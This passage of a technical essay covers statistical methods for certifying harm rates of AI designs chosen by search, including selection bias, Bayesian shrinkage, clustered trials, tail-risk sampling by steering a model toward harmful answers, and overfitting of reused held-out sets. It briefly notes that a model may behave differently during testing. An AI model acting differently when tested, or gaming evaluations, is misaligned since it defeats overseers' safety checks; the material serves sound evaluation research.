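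If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, the zoom interval shrinks to the ordinary one. In the running example it does not shrink at all, because a design drops out only if it scores more than four margins above the winner, which means a score above about 17%, and the highest of the 1,000 scores is typically below 10%. The interval is two-sided, so its margin is 4.06 points and its upper end is 4.5%. If all but ten of the designs had scored above 20%, the margin would fall to 2.81 points and the upper end to 3.2%. The method can also use known correlations between the errors to narrow the interval.

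### Data carving and data fission

A developer who runs a small fresh test may still want to use the selection score. Sample splitting ignores the search data when testing the winner, and Fithian and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because the choice depended only on which design scored highest. Their alternative, data carving, conditions on the design having won and uses the remaining information in the search data. They proved that, under general conditions, some other test always does at least as well as data splitting and sometimes better.

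How much carving recovers again depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Suppose the predictor and the fresh test of the winner both have a standard error of 1 point. The fresh test alone gives an average upper limit of 2.71 + 1.645 ≈ 4.4%. If the runner-up is 0.3 points behind, adding the selection score by carving leaves the limit at 4.4%, because a narrow winner's score adds almost no information about its true rate. If the runner-up is 2 points behind, the limit falls to about 3.2%. Unlike purely conditional limits, carved limits cannot become arbitrarily high, because the fresh data always rule out extreme values. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) gives such a bound for several extensions of the conditional method.

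Carving is also worthwhile only if the winner has enough search trials to add much to the fresh ones. In the earlier even split of 10,000 trials, the winner has 50 search trials and 5,000 fresh ones, so reusing the 50 could add at most 1% to the evidence.

Data fission is for cases where each design has only one score, so there is nothing to split. The developer adds random noise e to each score s before choosing, then recovers information from the original scores. In the simplest version, the noise has the same standard deviation as the predictor's error. The sum s + e and the difference s − e then have independent errors, so the developer can choose by the sum and estimate from the difference.

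This method makes both the choice and the estimate noisier. In the running example, the winner's true rate rises from 2.71% to 3.13%, and the estimate has a standard error of 1.41 points, so the average upper limit is 5.5%. Changing the amount of noise lowers the average limit to 5.4% at best, still well above the Bonferroni limit.

That seems to contradict *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, in which Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a version of fission clearly better than widened intervals. They added noise to the estimates, chose the largest, and compared the fission interval for that winner with an ordinary interval widened to allow for the selection. The fission interval was much narrower at every sample size and noise level they tried. With 100 candidates, it was narrower even than the best possible interval centred on the winner's own estimate.

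But their measure was total width, and a safety claim depends only on the upper end. In the running example, a two-sided Bonferroni interval runs from −3.6% to 4.5% (8.1 points wide), and the fission interval runs from 0.4% to 5.9% (5.5 points wide). The Bonferroni interval stays centred on the winner's flattering score, so most of its extra width lies on the low side, where it doesn't affect the safety claim.

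Randomising the choice itself is a more efficient way to add randomness. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) pick each candidate with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The developer sets how much quality to give up on average, which determines the amount of randomness. Because the probability of each choice is known exactly, the correction for it is too. In their example with normal data, the purely conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. Data splitting gave intervals of similar length to theirs but chose clearly worse winners, and the zoom intervals failed the conditional standard. Randomising the choice is probably the best option for a developer who needs that standard and has no fresh data, but it has to be in place before the search.

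### The Bayesian objection

There is a serious argument that a good enough predictor needs no correction at all. The scores so far have been unbiased for each given design. A Bayesian predictor meets a different standard. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the true harm rates, and updates it on the data D. For each design it reports the posterior mean, which is the expected harm rate given the data:

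q_k = E[h_k | D].

If the search uses only D and the reports computed from it, then fixing D also fixes the winner w. It follows that

E[h_w | D] = q_w.

The winner's expected harm rate equals the predictor's estimate. This holds for any number of designs and any rule for choosing among them. It also holds for adaptive searches, as long as the predictor takes every result into account.

In the running example, the true rates have mean μ = 5% and standard deviation τ = 1 point. The posterior mean for a design with score s is

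q = μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

which pulls each score halfway back to 5%. The winner's 0.42% becomes 2.71%, exactly its true average. The posterior standard deviation is 0.71 points, so the 95% upper limit is 3.9%, lower than the Bonferroni limit. This shrinkage is also the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed for the optimizer's curse. Unlike the conditional limit, it doesn't depend on the runner-up at all. A design that scores 0.42% has the same expected harm rate whether it won by a hair or by two points.

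The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this property in 1994, and it became known as his selection paradox. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated it with a simulation of drug tests. In each run, he drew ten true effects from the prior and added noise with four times the prior's variance to get the measured effects. He picked one drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measured effect in another 500. In theory, the true effect should rise by an average of 0.20 for each unit of measured effect under either method. The simulated slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had higher measured effects, a given measured effect predicted the same true effect in both groups.

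LawZero is trying to build a predictor of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Scientist AI that approximates the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. It would answer questions about harm by averaging over possible explanations of the data. If it reported exact posteriors from a prior that matched reality, a developer could search a million designs and accept the winner's estimate without adjusting it.

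### Where the Bayesian argument breaks down

The equation is correct, so the replies concern its premises, one of which is the choice of prior. Senn's simulation drew the drugs independently from a known population, so the other nine results carried no information about the tenth. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that Dawid, Senn and others traced the paradox to this independence. If the drugs instead belong to a chemical family whose average effect is uncertain, the equation still holds, but the winner's posterior depends on how many other drugs there were and how well they did.

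Senn gives a formula for this case. Suppose the winner has a measured effect of 3, the 99 related drugs average 1, and the noise has half the prior's variance. With these same data, the winner's posterior mean is 2 if the drugs are independent, about 2.2 if the family shares a quarter of the prior variance, about 1.7 if it shares three quarters, and about 1.0 if it shares all of it. Candidate AI designs are often variations on one recipe, so a developer also has to choose how much of the prior variance to treat as shared, and the winner's estimate depends on that choice.

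The thousand scores can help to set the prior because they show the average and the overall spread, but they don't show how much of the spread is real. If the developer believes that the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of half a point, when it is really 1 point, the limit can be badly wrong. The scores have a variance of 2, so the developer attributes 1.75 of it to real differences and shrinks the winner's lead by only an eighth. This gives the winner an estimate of 1.0% and an upper limit of 1.8%. That limit is right in only about one search in ten, and the developer could discover the mistake only by running real tests.

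*Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (Harville, 2022) disputes the conventional view stated in its title for data that reach the analyst only if they pass a filter. It argues for a posterior that accounts for the filter, which is equivalent to using a different prior. An outside reviewer who sees only the designs a company chose to submit has data filtered in this way.

A trained network also only approximates its posterior, and a search favours designs for which the approximation fails. Suppose the predictor has a blind spot for five of the 1,000 designs. They do harm in 20% of trials, but the predictor's scores for them centre on 1%, with the usual scatter. The blind spot changes the predictor's average error across all 1,000 designs by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a check on randomly chosen designs would probably miss it. Yet one of the five would win about three quarters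 of all searches. The predictor therefore has to be right about the designs it rates best, not just right on average, but a powerful search may reach designs unlike anything in the training data.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, a misspecified model or too little data, and that limited computing power restricts how closely the network can match it. They also warn that the network's quick answers may be brittle on unfamiliar inputs, and propose safety margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. They prove that, with enough computation, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be highly confident when the true posterior is not. But a search doesn't draw cases at random, and if it covers enough designs, it can find these rare cases.

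Their main safety theorem does not fill this gap. It concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors, and it excludes adversarial queries and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. A single honest mistake about a design is enough to make it win. A Bayesian predictor would still be very useful for choosing what to build, and its estimates would be far less inflated than raw scores. But to rely on its estimate for the winner, a developer needs evidence from real tests that it is calibrated on winners.

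### An exception for updates

Reusing the selection data makes a test stricter in one case. A company picks the best of several models on a set of test items, later trains an update of that model, and wants to know whether the update is better than the original. Normally it would discard the old items and run both models on new ones. Chen and Li (2026) proved in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that, under certain conditions, it may reuse the old items.

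Reusing the items that selected the incumbent usually makes an update's gain look too small, because the estimated gain is the update's score minus the incumbent's, and selection has inflated the incumbent's score on those items. In Chen and Li's experiments, the incumbents' scores were too high by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points on average, depending on the study and the model family, and reuse understated the gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

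Reusing the old items also saves money, because the company already has the incumbent's answers on them. Each old item needs one new model call, while a fresh item needs two. With 256 old items and a budget of 256 calls, the company can compare the models on 256 items instead of 128.

The test itself looks only at the items on which the two models differ. Let b be the number that the incumbent got wrong and the update got right, and c the number for which the reverse is true. The update passes if

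2^−(b+c) × Σ C(b+c, r) ≤ 0.05,

where the sum runs over r from b to b+c. The left side is the probability of at least b heads in b+c tosses of a fair coin. Even an update that makes no new errors needs five corrections to pass. On the old items alone, no update can therefore replace an incumbent that made four errors or fewer.

A measured gain that is too small on average does not guarantee a low rate of false passes, so Chen and Li bound that rate directly. They hold fixed the set of items on which the two models differ. If the update is no better than the incumbent, each of these items favours the update with probability at most one half. Switching one item from favouring the incumbent to favouring the update lowers the incumbent's score, which makes the incumbent less likely to have won the original selection. Knowing that the incumbent did win therefore makes a result in the update's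 favour less likely, so the chance of a false pass stays at or below 5%.

The proof allows any correlation between models on the same item, which matters because models built from the same base tend to fail on the same items. It requires that the items are independent draws from one distribution and that each answer is scored as right or wrong. The company must also have picked the incumbent by its number of right answers, and must have fixed the recipe for the update without looking at the old items. The last condition is easy to break. Chen and Li construct a case with 19 items and two possible updates, neither of them a real improvement. The company passes 2.8% of the time if it fixes the update in advance, but 5.3% of the time, just over the permitted 5%, if it picks whichever update scores better on the old items.

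Chen and Li tried the method on 224 sets of models built from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. In 48 sets for classifying bank customers' questions, half of the updates followed a recipe meant to help and half followed recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. With a budget of 256 calls, the reuse test passed 22 of the 24 helpful updates and none of the others. A test on fresh items alone passed 21 of the helpful updates and none of the others. In 64 sets on a word-inflection task, with a mix of old and fresh items, the reuse test passed 26 of 32 helpful updates and the fresh test passed 28. Neither result shows that reuse leads to better decisions. Reuse had its clearest advantage in 112 earlier sets, all with updates that helped, where it passed 99 and the fresh test passed 86, but Chen and Li made that comparison after the fact.

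None of this supports an absolute claim, such as a harm rate below 5%. The incumbent's luck makes the test stricter only because the test subtracts the incumbent's score. An absolute claim about the incumbent involves no subtraction, so the same luck makes the model look safer than it is. The update's score on the old items isn't safe to use either, because it can inherit some of that luck. In most of the experiments it was too high, by up to 1.5 points. An update that lowers the harm rate from 8% to 7% is a real improvement and should pass the comparison, but it still fails a 5% limit.

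## How many fresh trials one frozen design needs

A fresh test needs no assumptions about the predictor's errors. In the simplest case, the developer freezes one design and runs it on one test that nobody has used before. The number of trials needed depends on the claimed limit on the harm rate and on how far below it the design's true rate lies.

### Upper limits on the harm rate

Suppose the design does harm in x of n independent trials. The exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the harm rate U that solves

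Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to x and α is the allowed probability of error. The left side is the chance of seeing x harms or fewer if the true rate is U. With α at 5%, this formula gives the earlier pass rule of at most 224 harms in 5,000 trials. It is the best default for counting harmful outcomes, especially when there are few of them. The familiar formula based on a standard error gives a margin of zero after a test with no harms, however short the test was.

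If there are no harms, the equation simplifies to (1 − U)ⁿ = α. To show that the rate is below a limit L, the developer then needs at least ln α / ln(1 − L) harm-free trials.

| Limit to show | Harm-free trials, 95% confidence | Harm-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

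Since −ln 0.05 is about 3, the 95% limit after n harm-free trials is roughly 3/n. This rule of three helps check other people's claims, because 600 harm-free trials can support no limit lower than about 0.5%. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses a similar factor of about three for self-driving cars. The rule applies only when no trial caused harm, and a 99% limit uses 4.6 instead of 3.

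Hoeffding's inequality applies to trials that end in a score between 0 and 1, such as a severity rating, instead of a yes or no. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is no higher than the observed average over n trials plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n). The inequality ignores how much the scores vary, so its limits are loose when harm is rare. If a design does harm in 27 of 1,000 trials, the exact limit is 3.7% and Hoeffding's is 6.6%. Showing a 1% limit would take about 15,000 harm-free trials with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 299 with the exact method. Its simple form is more useful in proofs about many candidates, which the next section covers.

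### Giving a good design a fair chance to pass

A test that requires 99 trials without harm rarely passes a bad design, but it also fails most good ones. The winner in the running example has a true harm rate of about 2.7%, which meets a 3% limit, yet its chance of completing 99 trials without harm is 0.973⁹⁹, or less than 7%.

The test's power is the chance that an acceptable design passes. A developer can raise it by allowing a few harms and running enough extra trials to keep the risk of a false pass at 5%. The table shows how many trials this requires for a 3% limit.

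| Design's true harm rate | Chance of passing 99 trials with no harm allowed | Trials for at least an 80% chance of passing | Harms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 157 | 1 |
| 1% | 37% | 303 | 4 |
| 2% | 14% | about 1,540 | 35 |
| 2.7% | 7% | about 19,000 | about 530 |

The number of trials needed depends far more on the gap between the true rate and the limit than on the true rate. If the requirement were 5% instead of 3%, the 2.7% design would need only about 460 trials, with 15 harms allowed. A developer who can't run 19,000 trials should consider, before the test, whether a looser claim would still be useful.

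To choose the size of the test, the developer has to guess the true harm rate, and the optimizer's curse can make that guess too low. The winner's selection score averages 0.42%. A developer who took that as the true rate would plan 157 trials with one harm allowed and expect to pass 86% of the time, but the real chance would be about 7%. The false-pass guarantee would still hold, but the developer would waste the test, so it is better to plan with a shrunken estimate like the Bayesian one.

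### What counts as one trial

The formulas require independent trials on tasks drawn from the mix described in the claim. Suppose a developer runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no harm. If those were 300 independent trials, the upper limit would be 1%. But if each task either always or never leads to harm, repeating it adds no information, so the developer has only 30 independent trials and the upper limit is 9.5%.

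Most cases fall in between. If N trials come in equal clusters of m, and any two outcomes in a cluster have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent trials for estimating the average rate is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

A test with 50 scenarios and 100 rewordings of each has 5,000 prompts. If results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, those prompts give about as much information as 459 independent ones. Adding more rewordings would never raise that figure above 500. When a clustered test finds no harm, a safe approach is to count each cluster as one trial. Here, that means 50 trials and an upper limit of 5.8% on the harm rate.

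Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report measured values of such correlations in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of one question and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Among the best twelve models, the correlation within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the 544 questions gave about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones.

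Repeated answers to the same question were much more alike. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right in 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all four tries at a question right 91% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time, because it usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. The model produced 3,264 answers, but the 95% margin on its single-try accuracy is 1.5 points either way, about what 370 independent trials would give.

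Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries. The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. If the claim is that a user can do sixteen similar tasks without an error, one trial is a block of sixteen tries, and the benchmark contains 136 such blocks. The error rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one model failed while the benchmark's makers were writing it.

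Repeating a request is still the only way to see a rare response to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer, but it complied with 74% of them at least once across 10,000 random answers to each.

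The harm rate for one request poorly predicts the rate for another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the estimated probability of harm often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst rewording. To estimate an overall harm rate, a developer should run many different tasks once each, unless new tasks cost much more than new runs. If the claim is about the training recipe, all the trials of one trained model also form a single cluster.

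### Rates too low to test

A system that handles a million requests a day and does harm in one of every million will do harm about once a day, and language models handle billions. A developer may therefore want to show that the rate of harm is much lower than the usual few thousand trials can establish.

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where critical systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A useful test would take even longer, because one that stops at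 the first failure is very likely to reject a good system or accept a bad one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and a program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

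After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. They accepted that prior evidence could help but doubted that a good track record would be enough. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no idea how often it succeeds, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

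AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers of 1993 because copies of a model are cheap to run. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would finish three million one-hour tasks in less than two weeks. A limit of one in a million may therefore be within the computing budget, although a limit of one in a billion would take the same copies 34 years.

Three million realistic and different tasks are harder to get, and so is an accurate enough grader. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that the calculation assumes the grader reports a failure if and only if one occurred. If the grader misses half of all harms, the true limit is twice the calculated one. A grader that raises one false alarm per thousand trials on average would fail a harmless design in 95% of the 2,995-trial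 tests. People can catch false alarms by reviewing what the grader flagged, but that review won't find the harms it missed.

### Adding what is already known

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues helped to develop, is meant to use prior evidence while limiting its influence on the result. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior distribution, but in this method the assessor states only one or two beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

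Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the harm rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.01% and the other 10% just above 1%, since an unacceptable design is hardest to detect when it barely exceeds the limit. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the lower rate and L for the limit. After n harm-free trials, the assessor's confidence is

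θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

Confidence reaches 95% after 76 trials, compared with 299 without the prior belief. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives a similar example for a limit of one in 100 million. With 90% prior confidence in a stricter target, the assessor needs 75.5 million failure-free runs, compared with about 300 million from testing alone. The prior belief again reduces the number of runs by a factor of about four, which is far too little to close the gap that worried Littlewood and Strigini.

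Stronger prior beliefs further reduce the number of trials needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on less than 0.05% of demands. Before any testing, the expert has to assume a failure probability of 1.05%, because the remaining 1% of belief could all lie on a system that always fails. After 50 failure-free trials, the figure drops to 0.057%, but it can't fall below 0.05% unless the expert also gives some probability to a lower rate, for instance by allowing that the system may have no faults. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program, but it is hard to defend for a large neural network.

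Prior confidence in the winner of a search has to come from something other than its raw selection score, such as real tests of earlier winners. Researchers have since relaxed some of the method's other assumptions. For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the requirement that trials be independent.

### Making failures more common

Another reply is to test the system under harder conditions than it will meet in use. Salako and colleagues set out when this works. Divide the tasks into types, let qᵢ be the failure rate on type i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of that type in the test and in deployment. If the test contains more of the types with high failure rates, and the tasks within each type are the same as in deployment, then

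Σ bᵢqᵢ ≤ Σ aᵢqᵢ.

An upper limit from the hard test is therefore also valid for deployment. In the earlier example, a design does harm in 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of misuse attempts. The harm rate would be 11% in a test with equal numbers of each, but 3.8% in deployment if a tenth of requests were misuse attempts. The inequality adds a safety margin, but it does not alone justify a lower limit than the one from the test. To support a lower limit, the developer must know the share of each type of request and have evidence about the easier types.

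The argument fails if the developer is wrong about which tasks are hard. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software has any clear equivalent of mechanical stress, and human intuition is a bad guide to what is hard for AI. When Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of question, the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64).

A long record without a failure on the hard test can increase the amount of deployment evidence needed. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 95% confident that the system does no worse in deployment than in the test. The remaining 5% allows for a system that is almost perfect in the test but unacceptable in deployment. Each test success is stronger evidence for such a system than for one that is merely good in both settings. More test successes at first reduce the deployment evidence needed, but past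 a certain point the requirement rises without limit. The assessor can avoid this only with evidence that rules out such a mismatch between test and deployment.

Angell and colleagues make the model more dangerous instead of the tasks. They find a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful answers from safe ones, push the model along it, and sample answers x₁ to x_k from this unsafe version. If p(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, q(x) is the same probability for the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the harm rate is

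(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weights p/q correct for the unsafe version's greater tendency to do harm, so the estimate is unbiased. The method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

These estimates depend on access to the model's weights and on an automated judge. A finite sample can also miss harmful answers that the original model writes but the unsafe version rarely does, which usually makes the estimate too low. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary runs found no harm, so it is weak evidence about much rarer events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it needs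 no unsafe version. The method repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in harm.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test was too small to catch. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even if the test produced no harmful responses, some requests will have higher probabilities than others, and the highest probabilities show a trend.

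Q(n) is the probability of the behaviour that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If one request in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in n take it to about 1.8, so the worst request in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

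They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were much further off, and 34% were too low. Most experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

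Such a forecast is a good reason to reject a design or to test it further. It can't replace an upper limit, because it has no known probability of being too low. It also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as those in deployment. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or if the model behaves differently during testing.

Evidence from real use avoids some of this mismatch. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the example of self-driving cars to propose releasing a new system on a small scale and expanding only as safe operation accumulates. An AI developer could do the same with a frozen design, provided it can detect harms in use and the first users can accept the risk of a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

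## How many candidates one held-out set can judge

Good test items are expensive to write and grade, so developers often use the same held-out set for many designs, whether to compare several finalists or to get feedback during the search. How many designs they can judge with one set depends on whether its results influence which designs they try next, and on how much each result reveals.

### Designs fixed in advance

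Suppose the developer has fixed K designs before anyone sees a held-out result. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the harm rate observed on n items is more than ε from the true rate to 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the K rates is that far off is at most the sum of the K separate chances, or 2K exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the result equal to an allowed error probability δ gives

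n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many items, all K observed rates are probably within ε of the truth together, so the developer can choose a winner by any rule and quote its rate with a margin of ε. For a margin of 2 percentage points and a δ of 5%, the formula gives these sizes:

| Designs fixed in advance | Held-out items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 10,400 |
| 1,000 | 13,200 |
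| 1,000,000 | 21,900 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of designs requires only about 2,900 more items. This is the Bonferroni correction again, but it is better justified here than before because random sampling determines the size of the errors, so the developer doesn't have to guess how wrong a predictor might be.

When harm is rare, the exact binomial limit needs fewer items. If the winner does harm on 3% of items and the highest rate allowed is 5%, the exact limit with an allowed error of δ/K for each design needs about 1,600 items for a thousand designs and 3,000 for a million. Both calculations count items, not runs. Every design has to run on every item, so testing a thousand designs on 13,200 items requires 13.2 million runs.

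### When held-out results steer the search

The formula no longer holds if earlier results influence which designs come later. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They asked how many queries an analyst can make to one dataset when each query may depend on earlier answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how quickly reusing a held-out set can produce misleading scores. Suppose the designs are filters that label requests as dangerous or harmless by coin toss, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The search scores k of these filters on n held-out items, and their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). It keeps the half that scored above 50%, whose average lead of about 0.4/√n is due only to luck. It then builds a new filter that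 takes a majority vote of the ones it kept, and scores it on the same items.

On any held-out item, each of the m kept filters is right slightly more often than not. In a vote, their combined lead grows in proportion to m, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √m. The vote's accuracy on the held-out items is therefore about

Φ(0.8√(m/n)) ≈ ½ + (1/π)√(m/n),

and since m is about k/2, the optimism is roughly 0.23√(k/n).

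With 1,000 random filters and 13,200 items, the vote is right on 56% of the held-out items and 50% of new requests. The held-out set could measure 1,000 fixed designs to within 2 points, but it overstates the vote's accuracy by 6 points. Picking the best of the 1,000 filters would have overstated accuracy by only 1.4 points. With as many random filters as items, the vote appears to be 71% accurate.

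Dwork and colleagues describe an analyst who has n samples of d attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst notes whether each attribute's average in the sample is positive or negative, then adds up the attributes, giving each one the sign of its average. The resulting model has an apparent fit of √(2d/(πn)) and a true fit of zero. A developer can unintentionally do something similar when building a filter, by running a search that tries many small changes and keeps every one that seems to help.

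*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which the analyst picked 500 of 10,000 random attributes, after checking that each correlated with the label in the same direction on 10,000 held-out items as in the training data. The classifier built from them scored over 63% on those held-out items, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

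The union bound can still cover an adaptive search if K counts every design the search might have built, as with the Bonferroni correction. A thousand keep-or-drop results can lead to 2^1000 different votes, and putting that number into the formula gives about 870,000 items. The error bound grows like √(k/n), as the attack's optimism does, so we can't expect a much better guarantee for a search that gets this much information about every design. Revealing less in each answer allows more queries.

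### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to a held-out set. The search also has unrestricted access to a development set. For each query about a design, the algorithm computes the design's harm rate on both sets. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, it returns the development rate, which reveals only that the held-out rate is close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

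With a threshold of 4 points, the algorithm reports 3% for a design that scores 3% on the development set and 4% on the held-out set. If the held-out score is 9% instead, the algorithm reports a figure near 9% and reduces the budget by one. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that a result just above or below it doesn't reveal the exact held-out rate.

The noise provides differential privacy, a property first developed to protect people's records. Replacing any single item in the held-out set barely changes the probability of any answer, so the search can't adapt its designs to individual items.

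For m queries, a margin τ and an error probability β, every answer is within τ of the true rate with probability at least 1 − β, as long as the budget lasts and n is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × B.

For large budgets, a second version of the bound replaces B with roughly √B. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the search overfits the development set fewer than about n² times. In the experiment with random attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy, although Dwork and colleagues ran it with looser settings than their proof requires.

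### The Ladder

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's mechanism for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. If a submission beats the previous best score by some margin η, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by the margin η only about 1/η times, however many designs the search submits. A list of which submissions improved and their scores is enough to describe the whole history, which greatly reduces the number of designs the union bound has to cover. With a suitable η, the error in the reported best score after k submissions is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the search follows. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k / n), even for designs fixed in advance.

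The majority vote gains little against the Ladder. Only about seven of 1,000 random filters set a new record, even when no margin is required, and the Ladder gives no useful information about the rest. The drawback is that a design that doesn't set a record gets no estimate.

The protection also weakens when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the held-out set needs on the order of M/ε³ items, ignoring logarithms, to keep the error within ε. A developer who runs twenty search agents in parallel, each with its own Ladder, faces the same problem if the agents share what they learn.

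### What the proofs cost

If the algorithm returns exact averages, the number of held-out items, n, has to grow in proportion to the number of queries. Adding independent noise to each answer allows about n² queries. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can validly answer more than about n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered this limit to about n², nearly matching the number that noise allows. Both limits apply when the data have many dimensions, as text does. They don't apply to the Ladder, because it doesn't estimate every design's score.

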